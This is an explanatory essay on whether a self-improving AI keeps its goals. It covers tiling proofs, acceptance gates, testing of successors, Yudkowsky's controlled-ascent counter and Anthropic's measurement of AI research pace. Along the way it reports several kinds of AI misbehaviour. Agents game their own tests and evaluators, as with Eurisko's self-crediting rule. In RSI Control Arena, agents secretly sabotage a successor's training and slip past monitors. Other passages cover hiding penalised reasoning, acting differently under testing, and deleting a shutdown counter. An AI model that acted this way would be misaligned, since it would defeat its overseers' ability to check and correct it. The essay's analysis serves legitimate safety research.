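If the AI's probability for a statement φ lies strictly between a and b, the AI is certain that it does. An assignment of probabilities with this property provably exists. Consider a statement H that means "the probability of H is less than 0.5". If H had probability 0.4, the AI would be certain that H's probability was below 0.5, so it would be certain of H, which contradicts the 0.4. If H had probability 0.6, the AI would be certain that H was false, which contradicts the 0.6. The only consistent value is 0.5. The AI can't know that the probability is exactly 0.5, but it can know that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower margin around 0.5.

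An AI of this kind can trust its own probabilities almost completely, while a system that reasons only with certainties cannot trust itself as much. The proof establishes that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, comes with an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it might give a 10 per cent chance that a distant digit of π is a 7 until it has had time to calculate the digit. The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices in a market, where a bet on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. It adjusts the prices so that no trader using a strategy that can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

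Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its future self. Suppose it estimates today how likely a statement is, given that tomorrow it will assign the statement a probability above 90 per cent. In the long run, its estimate will be at least about 90 per cent. It doesn't need to know what it will conclude tomorrow or why, so this is a form of Vingean reflection that avoids the Löbian obstacle.

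The theorem holds only approximately and in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The theorem also concerns the beliefs of one unchanging algorithm. An AI that rewrites itself may adopt a different algorithm, and it has to predict what the new version will do as well as what it will believe. In a 2017 article that Demski and Garrabrant cite, Garrabrant described another difficulty in using logical inductors to make decisions. An agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. If it wrongly believes that a rewrite would be harmful, it won't make the rewrite and so may never discover the mistake.

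### From proofs to expected utility

Most of the theorems about tiling concern agents that look for a proof that their goal is achieved and act as soon as they find one. If the goal is at least 60 living trees, such an agent has no reason to prefer a successor that would grow 90. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) studied a slightly more ambitious agent, a meliorizer, which departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is better. Soares and Fallenstein had already shown that some agents of this general type can approve similar successors if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. The 2014 report showed that causal graphs (diagrams of which events influence which others) with a particular structure are one such environment. Nobody knows how to prove that the real world has those properties.

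In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski applies the programme to agents that maximise expected utility and sketches basic tiling results for them. He wants to show that an AI will have no reason to remove its safeguards, whether by editing itself or by manipulating people.

A property can fail to tile even when the AI has no difficulty with proofs. Suppose someone who predicts decisions reliably offers an AI a bet on a coin. If the coin lands tails, he will ask the AI for $100. If it lands heads, he will pay the AI $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an AI that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, while one that would refuse expects nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, an AI that decides by its updated beliefs sees only a loss of $100, so it refuses. Such an AI would therefore want to rewrite itself before the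 toss into one that pays.

Demski studies several versions of updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses a complete plan using its original beliefs and keeps to it. In the coin example, such an agent pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. It still responds to evidence, because the plan can prescribe different actions after different observations. But its earliest and least informed beliefs determine how much weight each possibility gets. An updateless AI that starts with badly mistaken beliefs may keep following a plan based on them for a long time.

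### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the gate, the component that accepts or rejects each proposed version of the AI. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else.

For any given gate, the proof constructs a program that the gate judges wrongly. The program contains its own description, which a standard theorem of computing makes possible. It runs the gate on itself and the present version, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a change that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Gates that make random choices also fail, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time, as do gates that only have to find one improvement among the proposals they receive.

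Moser and colleagues acknowledged that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs compute. Their construction is more interesting because it requires a candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate's result, and an AI that writes its own successors may well be able to study the gate that will test them.

The theorem allows a gate that never accepts a bad change. The gate could reject every change, or accept a change only if it finds a correct proof within a fixed time. Such a gate also rejects some good changes, as a Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues also considered a gate that runs each candidate for a limited time and examines a limited number of proposals. This gate can reliably find improvements in the score it measures, but they constructed a chain of updates in which that score rises at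 every step while true performance falls.

### What the proof would have to be about

A complete solution to the tiling problem would let the parent AI prove that its successor would pursue G, but not that G was the right goal or that G's terms would keep their meaning in a better model of the world.

The proof would also depend on assumptions about the environment, as Hibbard objected in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An AI can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but to prove something about the world it must assume prior probabilities for what it will observe and for how reliable its memory is. Hibbard considered these numbers arbitrary and concluded that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

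He was right that a proof about the world can't be more certain than its assumptions. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, also argued in 2013 that proofs can improve safety without guaranteeing it. But the comparison with statistics leaves out how errors accumulate. If an AI approves a million rewrites by separate statistical judgements, each one may add a new error. If it proves them all from the same assumptions, the proofs hold for every rewrite as long as those assumptions are true, though a false one can undermine them all. People can also check one list of assumptions more thoroughly than a million judgements.

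Hibbard's other objection, that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, has gained force since 2014. The tiling theorems assume an agent whose goal and decision rule are explicit formulas, but a trained neural network contains only numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can identify the part that encodes its goal. Researchers can prove some things about small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined networks from a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons, and proved, for instance, how one would respond whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. But a large language model has billions of parameters, and there is no formula for "benevolent" to check it against.

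Defenders of the programme can reply that they never expected a real AI to rely on formal proofs alone. But without an explanation of how an idealised agent could trust its successor, nobody fully understands what would justify that trust in a real AI. A capable AI might solve the problem itself, but perhaps only after the early period in which Yudkowsky expected most of the drift in its goals.

Existing tools can prove much narrower things about the code around a model. An AI agent today usually consists of a language model and code that calls it, passes its output to other tools and stores the results. Some agents can edit this code. SEVerA, a system published in 2026, checks the edited code against contracts, which are formal statements of what the code must do. A contract for a purchasing agent might require that its total spending never exceed the budget. If the new code passes the check,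 it will keep spending within the budget however the model behaves, provided the contract covers every way the agent can spend money.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself must carry a proof that the system keeps the required properties. She argues that this idea is worth revisiting because verification and language models have improved. The approach is attractive for safety because a small, trusted program can check a proof even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable.

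Checks of this kind avoid the Löbian obstacle because a separate checker, which the agent can't edit, examines every version, so the new code doesn't approve its own successors. This puts Weaver's cruder remedy into practice and has the same limit. The checker could confirm that the purchasing agent stays within its budget through a thousand rewrites, but not that it is still buying what its owner needs.

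## Testing each new version before it takes over

Nobody can yet write a language model's goals as a formula, so nobody can prove that its successor will keep them. Builders usually test the successor instead. The AI or its builders propose a change, and the builders test the changed version while the old one stays in charge. If the new version meets a fixed list of requirements, it takes over. If it fails, or if a fault appears later, the builders roll back to a saved copy of the old version.

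This kind of gate needs only examples of how the system should behave. It can accept a useful change that nobody could prove useful, so it avoids the Gödel machine's main weakness. But tests cover a finite number of cases, and rolling back restores only the software. It can't reverse a purchase the new version made or recall an email it sent.

### Wisdom tournaments

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments", tests in which an AI finds out how it would behave with false information or damaged reasoning. He thought people gain much of their wisdom by compensating for their own faults. Science, for example, corrects for the human habit of defending a belief after taking sides. An AI that reasoned well from the start might never learn such corrections, so it might cope badly with an unexpected error. Its builders could introduce errors on purpose to see whether it recovers.

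Builders usually prepare an AI for the problems they foresee, so passing an ordinary test doesn't show that it could handle a problem they had missed. In a tournament, the AI would suppress what it knows about a problem and solve it again. The tree-growing AI, for instance, could ask what it would have done if nobody had warned it that "trees" might mean living trees. If it would have failed, it would look for an improvement that could have prevented the failure. The improvement must be general, and must not use more advance knowledge of the answer than a person had when first solving the problem. A rule against counting dead trunks would not qualify, but a habit of asking about ambiguous words might.

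The hardest tournaments would combine unreliable simulated hardware, random changes to the software, false facts, bad ethical advice and an instinct to kill. An AI that stayed Friendly through these would be very robust. The obvious way to run the test is to create a copy of the AI, but the copy might be hostile, and Yudkowsky thought that isolating it in secure software would put only one small barrier in its way. His best idea was a "shadowself", an altered self that the AI imagines inside its own mind. The AI would see all the shadowself's thoughts without revealing its own, and would stop the exercise if the shadowself began planning to escape. One layer of safeguards would handle problems twice as bad as expected, and a second would handle problems ten times as bad. If the weaker layer ever failed, he advised giving up the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

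Yudkowsky admitted that he was "not quite sure" how to make this safe, and he reserved tests of Friendliness for mature AIs. A young AI would take only tests of reasoning, with its goals unchanged. The AI also runs the tournament and judges the result, so an AI with bad goals would have a reason to report that it had passed. Tournaments might strengthen an AI that is already Friendly, but the builders would need some other way to find out whether an AI is Friendly.

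### The four-stage loop

Today's self-modifying systems are mostly language models that revise their own instructions, memory, tools or training. In their October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues divide this process into four stages, in which the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes changes, evaluates them and installs the ones that pass. The evaluation should also check whether a change has damaged older abilities. Any part without an accepted change stays as it was.

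For example, a coding agent that keeps submitting programs without testing them could respond at three levels, each of which needs a different test.

| What the agent changes | Example | What the test has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| How it does its task | It adds an instruction to run tests before submitting a program | The agent does better on programming tasks it has not seen |
| How it learns | It adopts a new rule for choosing training examples | An agent trained under the new rule does better |
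| How it revises the way it learns | It compares several possible rules, where it used to adjust one rule by counting failures | The new procedure leads to better agents than the old one would have |

Pu and colleagues express these levels in two equations, which look like this with simplified notation:

h′ = A_B(h, E)

(B′, U′) = U(B, h′, F).

Here h is how the system does its task, and B is the set of choices that govern how it learns, such as which examples it trains on. A_B is the learning process under those choices, and E is new experience. U is the procedure that revises B, using feedback F on earlier attempts. A prime marks the next version. U appears on both sides of the second equation because the procedure can write its own replacement. Pu and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that replace this procedure and then use the new one in later rounds.

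The gate is least reliable for changes to U. Such a change can affect which candidates reach the gate, what evidence comes with them and even the standard for passing, so a good safety record under the old procedure may not carry over to the new one. Testing U also takes a lot of resources, because a new procedure can be judged only by the later versions it produces. A fair comparison starts two copies from the same state with the same budget, has one use the old procedure and the other the new one, and then compares their successors. Such comparisons are rare. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies by Chen, Zhu and Zheng. In that review, 26 studies were labelled recursive self-improvement and claimed to have improved an improvement procedure, but only four of them gave the earlier and later procedures identical starting points and equal budgets.

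### How the risk adds up

Suppose that each new version has the same small probability ε of losing the intended goals, and that the versions are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The probability that n versions in a row all keep the goals is

(1 − ε)^n.

If each version has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals, the chance that 100 versions all do so is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that 1,000 versions all keep their goals, each version's chance of failing can be no higher than about one in 20,000.

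Showing that the failure rate is that low takes many tests. If the rate were ε, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent trials would be (1 − ε)^m. If the builders see no failures and this chance is below 5 per cent, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower than ε. For 1,000 versions, they would need about 58,000 trials without a failure, or about 92,000 if they saw one failure. With no failures, that is about 58 trials per version, so a million rewrites would take about 58 million. Testing on this scale takes time, which is one argument for pausing when self-improvement becomes rapid. Each trial also requires making a real update and then checking whether the goals survived, and nobody can yet check this reliably for a language model.

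The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they may share a cause, which can make the outcome better than predicted. If the 1 per cent risk comes entirely from a 1 per cent chance that the original design has a fatal flaw, there is a 99 per cent chance that all 100 versions will survive. The trials may not be independent either. If the flaw appears only when the AI has more freedom than the tests allow, 58,000 trials can miss it as easily as one. The failure rate may also change as the AI becomes more capable, which would make trials on early versions poor evidence about later ones.

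An AI can also lose a goal gradually, over many versions. Suppose the gate accepts any version that scores no more than one point below its predecessor on a 100-point test of good conduct. Fifty successive versions could each lose one point and pass, for a total loss of 50 points. The gate therefore has to compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

A self-improving AI may also propose many changes, and a test that is usually right will sometimes accept a bad one. If the test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad candidates and the AI proposes 100, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 per cent. Pu and colleagues describe a method called SGM that sets a fixed total allowance for error and divides it among the attempts. With a total allowance of 5 per cent, for example, the first decision might get 2.5 per cent, the next 1.25 per cent and so on, so the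 sum never exceeds 5 per cent. The standard becomes stricter with each attempt, so the test will reject more good changes.

Many existing tests are much weaker than those assumed in this example. Cheng and colleagues searched for compact sets of tests that would detect changes in a small coding agent's behaviour. According to Pu and colleagues, the sets Cheng's team found rejected 59.9 per cent of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, while the tests that came with the software rejected only 25.3 per cent. The new sets also wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the revisions that left its behaviour unchanged. These tests checked a program's behaviour, which is far easier to specify than a goal.

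### Experiments on getting better

Several systems already edit themselves and use the edited version to make further edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, is a coding agent that changes its own program. It is named after Schmidhuber's design but relies on tests instead of proofs. Pu and colleagues explain that its archive records which version produced which and keeps alternative branches, so the search can continue after a disappointing version. The outer procedure that manages the search stays fixed, so the system can't rewrite everything that governs its own improvement.

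Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built a similar system called SICA, short for self-improving coding agent. It could edit its code, instructions and tools, and each accepted version could write later edits. Pu and colleagues report that SICA's score rose from 17 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent over 15 self-edits, measured on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The run cost about $7,000 in fees for the underlying models.

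With 50 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. The gain of 36 points is too large to be chance alone, although picking the highest of several noisy scores somewhat exaggerates it. SICA clearly became better at programming. It is less clear that it became better at improving itself, because the experiment had no comparison in which the original agent kept making all the edits. The original agent might also have produced a higher best score just by making more attempts.

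Hyperagents, a later system, addresses this question more directly. One agent does the task, and a meta-agent can rewrite both that agent and itself. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 search iterations on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and compared it with a version whose meta-agent could not change. They also froze improved meta-agents and tested how well these could produce new task agents in a different field. Pu and colleagues count such comparisons among the strongest evidence that an improvement procedure has itself improved. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which evolving agents could lose their advantage over simple search when both had similar feedback and computing budgets.

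The scores in these experiments measure skill at a task, so a version could score highly and still have another kind of fault. For example, when other researchers poisoned Hyperagents' test tasks, later versions inherited a security flaw.

### Experiments on staying safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2026), Shao and colleagues looked for harm in agents that changed through updates to their model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which an agent carries out steps). Pu and colleagues report that safety deteriorated in selected cases of each kind of update. Shao and colleagues also tested repairs, but they measured repairs and task performance in different experiments, so their results can't establish whether a repaired agent would remain both useful and safe as it continued to change.

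In a related experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a web-browsing agent based on the language model GPT-4o kept a memory of its experience over 106 steps, while the model stayed the same. Memories of carrying out harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing requests made it safer, but also made it refuse more legitimate requests. A gate that tested only for usefulness or only for safety would have missed one of these problems.

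Training can also cause the damage. Qi and colleagues trained language models for one more round on harmless examples, then tested them with 330 prompts that made prohibited requests. The models complied more often than they had before the extra training.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such deterioration as it happened. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to improve its work on 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles each. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and truthfully answering questions that invite common misconceptions. Work on a task was to stop if quality levelled off, the risk of losing earlier gains became too high, or an answer satisfied none of the rules for its type of task.

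It was also to stop if the Goal Drift Index passed a threshold of 0.44. The index combines four measures of how far the model's answers have changed. Changes in meaning have a weight of 0.38, in the statistical pattern of the output 0.29, in structure 0.21 and in vocabulary 0.12. The researchers derived the weights from a small set of examples in which people had judged whether drift had occurred.

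| Type of task (63 of each) | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three areas, yet the truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations, including 91 cases in which the model made something up. The index measures how much answers change, and a false answer may differ from an earlier one no more than a corrected answer does. The name "goal drift" therefore overstates what the index measures. If each measure runs from 0 to 1 and the index is their weighted sum, an answer whose meaning changed completely could still score only 0.38 with the other three measures at zero.

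The rules on programming covered things that software can easily check, such as valid syntax and permitted imports, and the model followed them in all 1,260 cycles (63 tasks of 20 cycles each). If the cycles were independent trials, this result would support a failure rate below about 0.24 per cent. At that rate, the chance of getting through 1,000 versions without a failure would be only about 9 per cent. The cycles were not independent, however, because they were successive attempts at the same tasks.

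Several of the paper's figures conflict, so they call for some caution. It gives the share of tasks that reached a stable answer within the limit as both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent, and the number of tasks used for calibration as both 6 and 18.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave language models more freedom over what to change. Each of six models started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it and repeat, or declare that no further change was worthwhile. In each run, the model was given no goal, asked to make itself happier, or asked to make a better version of itself. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations.

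The two Claude models decided to stop in every run. GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs, and Stroganov let one of the other runs continue to version 101, past the usual limit of 20. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and lasted through the revisions, even in the longest run, although their wording kept changing.

This is mildly encouraging about drift, since the models could have removed those values from their prompts. But a model whose prompt praises honesty may still be dishonest, and Stroganov acknowledges that the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. The models' parameters also never changed, so each new prompt came from a model with the same training, which may be why the same values kept returning. An AI that retrained itself would not have this fixed source of values.

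### When the test changes with the system

A system can raise its score by doing better or by making the test easier, and a search guided only by the score does not favour doing better. This problem appeared in Eurisko, one of the earliest self-modifying programs, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored them by their worth. Yudkowsky quotes Lenat's account of a rule that reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

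Eurisko's rules could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard that Lenat added, so he moved a small part of the code out of their reach. Yudkowsky thought that this would work for a young AI, but that bans imposed from outside would not work in the long run. He preferred a ban that the AI understood and could relax as it became better at predicting the effects of a particular change.

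Recent systems have had subtler versions of Eurisko's problem. In a study by Guo and colleagues, described by Pu and colleagues, agents that wrote their own tests could keep passing them while doing worse on hidden tests. Leaving the decision to an external test reduced the damage. Song and colleagues found that a model reviewed code more favourably as the code got worse.

Pu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the evaluator and the agent's skills developed together. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one measure of report writing passed almost every case. A separate score for the agent's skills also improved, so some of the progress may have been real. But a measure that passes almost everything is no longer useful for separating good reports from bad ones, and a gate that relied on it would accept almost any change.

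Builders can tell a better system from an easier test by giving the old version's work to the new evaluator. Suppose the old evaluator passes 60 of the old version's 100 reports, and the new evaluator passes 95 of the new version's 100. If the new evaluator also passes 95 of the old reports, the new version has probably not improved, and the whole gain comes from a more lenient standard. Pu and colleagues recommend this kind of retesting whenever an evaluator changes. It makes the scores comparable but doesn't establish which evaluator is right, so the builders also need a reference that neither the system nor its evaluator can influence.

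Stroganov's study of system prompts included a partly independent check. Stroganov took questions that the models had used to test their new prompts, generated fresh answers under the old and new prompts, and asked a judge to choose between them without knowing which was which. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. These steps remove any bias towards the newer version or the answer shown first. But in each of the 76 comparisons, the judge was the model that had written the prompts, so it could still favour its own style or overlook its own mistakes. Its verdicts are therefore stronger evidence of the model's preferences than of real improvement.

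Adding more judges helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. A fixed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because every result gives the system some information about what passes. Pu and colleagues describe a method called REUSE that limits this information by telling the system only whether a candidate passed, not its score or the reasons. The information still accumulates, though. After 20 yes-or-no decisions there are about a million possible histories, and the method has to divide its allowance for error among all of them.

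Testing is hardest when a system tries to evade it. In a set of tests called RSI Control Arena, Zhou and Sehwag had AI agents secretly sabotage the training of a successor. Some attacks succeeded while the agent still did well on its assigned task. Monitors caught more attacks when they could read the agent's reasoning, but they still missed some. Builders can't simply train suspicious reasoning away, because Baker and colleagues found that punishing it may hide it without stopping the behaviour.

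Builders therefore have to keep the test out of the system's reach, but they also have to update it as the system improves. A test that was hard for one version may be trivial for a much more capable one, or may miss new ways that version could do harm. People can write harder tests, but the AI then has to wait for them to finish before it can continue improving itself.

### From behaviour to goals

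Even a perfectly protected test measures only behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got through the level skilfully but often went past the coin. The agent would have passed any test that left the coin in its usual place, even though it hadn't learned to seek the coin. The tree-growing AI could likewise pass with the wrong goal if every tree in its tests happened to be alive.

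Builders can vary the tests to distinguish between goals they have thought of, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. This is harder if the model responds to the test itself, like the one mentioned earlier that changed its behaviour because it expected retraining. A new version could behave well during testing and differently after taking over, even if its goals stayed the same.

The evidence is also uneven. Pu and colleagues examined six systems that reuse an improved procedure, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. They found more direct evidence about what the systems could do than about whether they still obeyed their constraints or whether people could still intervene. They propose a stricter standard, under which a run succeeds only if the system meets every essential requirement at every scheduled check. If a version in the middle discloses private data, the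 run fails, even if the first and last versions behave perfectly.

Even if researchers applied that standard to runs as short as the present ones, they would learn little about a long series of rewrites. If they had checked SICA's goals after each of its 15 edits and found them intact every time, they could rule out only failure rates above about 18 per cent per edit. A hundred successful checks on Hyperagents, one for each iteration, would lower that limit to about 3 per cent.

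## Slowing self-improvement so that checking keeps up

A rapidly improving AI may not leave enough time for testing. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI* that when a hard takeoff starts depends only on how much computing power the AI has and how good it is at rewriting its own code, not on how well anyone has checked its goals. Taking longer to develop AI makes this worse, because a later AI has more hardware available. A takeoff could then begin while the AI is less intelligent, and would go faster.

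Yudkowsky proposed controlled ascent, which means deliberately slowing self-improvement until human checking has caught up. He thought even a primitive system needed some form of this. When Lenat switched on Eurisko, the only protection against a hard takeoff was that one turned out to be impossible. Yudkowsky accepted that the risk had been tiny, but physicists on the Manhattan Project had reportedly put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million and still wrote a paper to rule it out. As far as he knew, nobody had ever treated Eurisko as a risk.

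### The improvements counter

The simplest kind of controlled ascent uses a counter that goes up by one whenever the system creates or improves a rule of thumb, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. When the programmers have checked the system and found nothing wrong, they press a button that validates every change made up until half an hour earlier, which removes those changes from the count. Yudkowsky imagined a system that makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day and suggested these thresholds.

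| Unvalidated improvements | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an alert |
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate code shuts the AI down if it is still running |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for learning that continues automatically after the AI stops trying to improve.

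Suppose the programmers validate everything and go on holiday for two weeks. At the normal rate, the AI makes 14,000 improvements while they are away. They get an alert on the tenth day, but the AI keeps working, and they check its changes when they return. If the rate rises to 5,000 a day after the first four days, the count reaches 50,000 on the fourteenth day, and the AI stops improving itself until they get back.

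A sudden jump gives the programmers less time. If the count is near zero at 3 a.m. and the rate rises to 10,000 an hour, the alert goes out at 4 a.m. and self-improvement stops at 8 a.m. Programmers who are awake and watching can keep validating the changes and let the system run at full speed. At 50,000 improvements a minute, self-improvement stops after one minute. The system therefore has to check the count after every improvement, because it could make three million improvements between hourly checks. Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm, but he thought programmers should be present for any steep improvement, even one that soon levelled off.

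He called the counter makeshift and admitted that it could fail in several ways. It counts changes without measuring how much each one matters. Fifty thousand changes that each make the AI one part in a million more capable add up to a gain of only about 5 per cent, yet they are enough to stop it. A hundred changes that each add 5 per cent make it about 130 times as capable without triggering the alert. An AI might therefore complete a takeoff with far fewer than 50,000 improvements. Validation is also weak, because pressing the button records only that someone looked and saw nothing wrong. The counter can prompt people to check the AI, but it can't improve their checks.

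The AI might also examine its own code, find that the counter switches off self-improvement for no stated reason, and remove it as a bug. Yudkowsky hoped that a threshold of fifty normal days' work would stop the AI before it got that far.

### Giving the AI a reason to slow down

A more capable AI has to agree to this safeguard, as to any other. It values self-improvement only as a way to greater Friendliness, so the programmers can give it a reason to slow down by adding a prediction that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may lead away from Friendliness.

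Yudkowsky's illustrative figures give a further step of long-term growth a desirability of +1,000 while guidance keeps up. Once 50,000 unchecked improvements have accumulated, the desirability falls to −100, so the AI stops and calls the programmers. Past 51,000, it falls to −10,000, and the AI suspends itself until they arrive. Only further improvements lose their value, so the AI doesn't undo earlier ones. An AI that understands the reason for the limit could also look for improvements the counter missed and report them.

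Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to work out for itself why it should slow down would probably be sound enough to handle a takeoff at any speed. A less mature AI can still accept a request to slow down if it treats its goal as uncertain and believes that it makes mistakes. It must also believe that it can't yet predict its programmers well enough to simulate their guidance, so this approach works only until the Bayesian Boundary, the point at which it can.

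An AI whose goals are already damaged may not accept any reason to slow down, so the separate code at 51,050 is a backup. Yudkowsky suggested leaving this code undocumented, provided the AI would later agree that its younger self had needed it.

He thought a permanent delay was "probably impossible to justify" to an AI with any reasonable goals, and he thought the same of a series of short delays that the AI came to see as loss of nerve. Waiting is useful only while it makes a good outcome more likely, and it leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as biological warfare or somebody else's hostile AI. Suppose an AI would have a 10 per cent chance of going wrong if it took off now. Each month of checking halves that risk but adds a 1 per cent risk of some other catastrophe. The first month removes 5 percentage points of risk, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. It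 is worth waiting three months, but a fourth would add more risk than it removed. If the outside risk were only 0.1 per cent a month, it would be worth waiting six months.

This reasoning assumes that checking works. If the programmers have no reliable way to find the remaining faults, months of checking may leave the risk at 10 per cent, and by the same reasoning the AI should not wait at all. People who find that risk unacceptable would want to wait for better methods.

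### How Anthropic measures its pace

Today's language models are improved by a company's staff and thousands of AI agents working together, so a counter inside one program would miss most of what happens. Laboratories have begun to measure the whole company instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

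Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company based the index on internal records such as staff messages.

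The figures on oversight are more relevant to controlled ascent. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reached a person, or one for every 600 agents. Staff also supervise tasks and review code, so they see more than those 50 cases. But software does most of this monitoring, while only a programmer could validate changes on Yudkowsky's counter.

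*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argued that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not show whether oversight is keeping pace with automated research, and proposed tracking both the automation and the oversight.

Human review can also slow development without anyone intending it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* connects the company's review bottleneck with Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits the pace once another step is sped up. Suppose that writing some code takes 80 hours and reviewing it takes 20. If AI writes it ten times as fast, the job takes 28 hours instead of 100, and review accounts for 20 of them. A company that wants to go faster will then try to shorten the review, which may be the only thing giving people time to check.

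### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more capable models, also sets a threshold for the pace of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

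In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold. It let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data for 11 weeks. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

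Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had met the threshold. In a filing for investors that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimates are consistent with both positions. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which may or may not count as a doubling due to AI.

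Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but argued that the details could help other developers speed up and so increase the danger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports the criticism that METR can't be much of a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

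Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much staff productivity would have to rise for overall progress to double. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads this as a speed-up of about 40 times, and suggests that about 5 times would be enough. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model have since reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This exceeds Redwood's threshold but is far below Anthropic's. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

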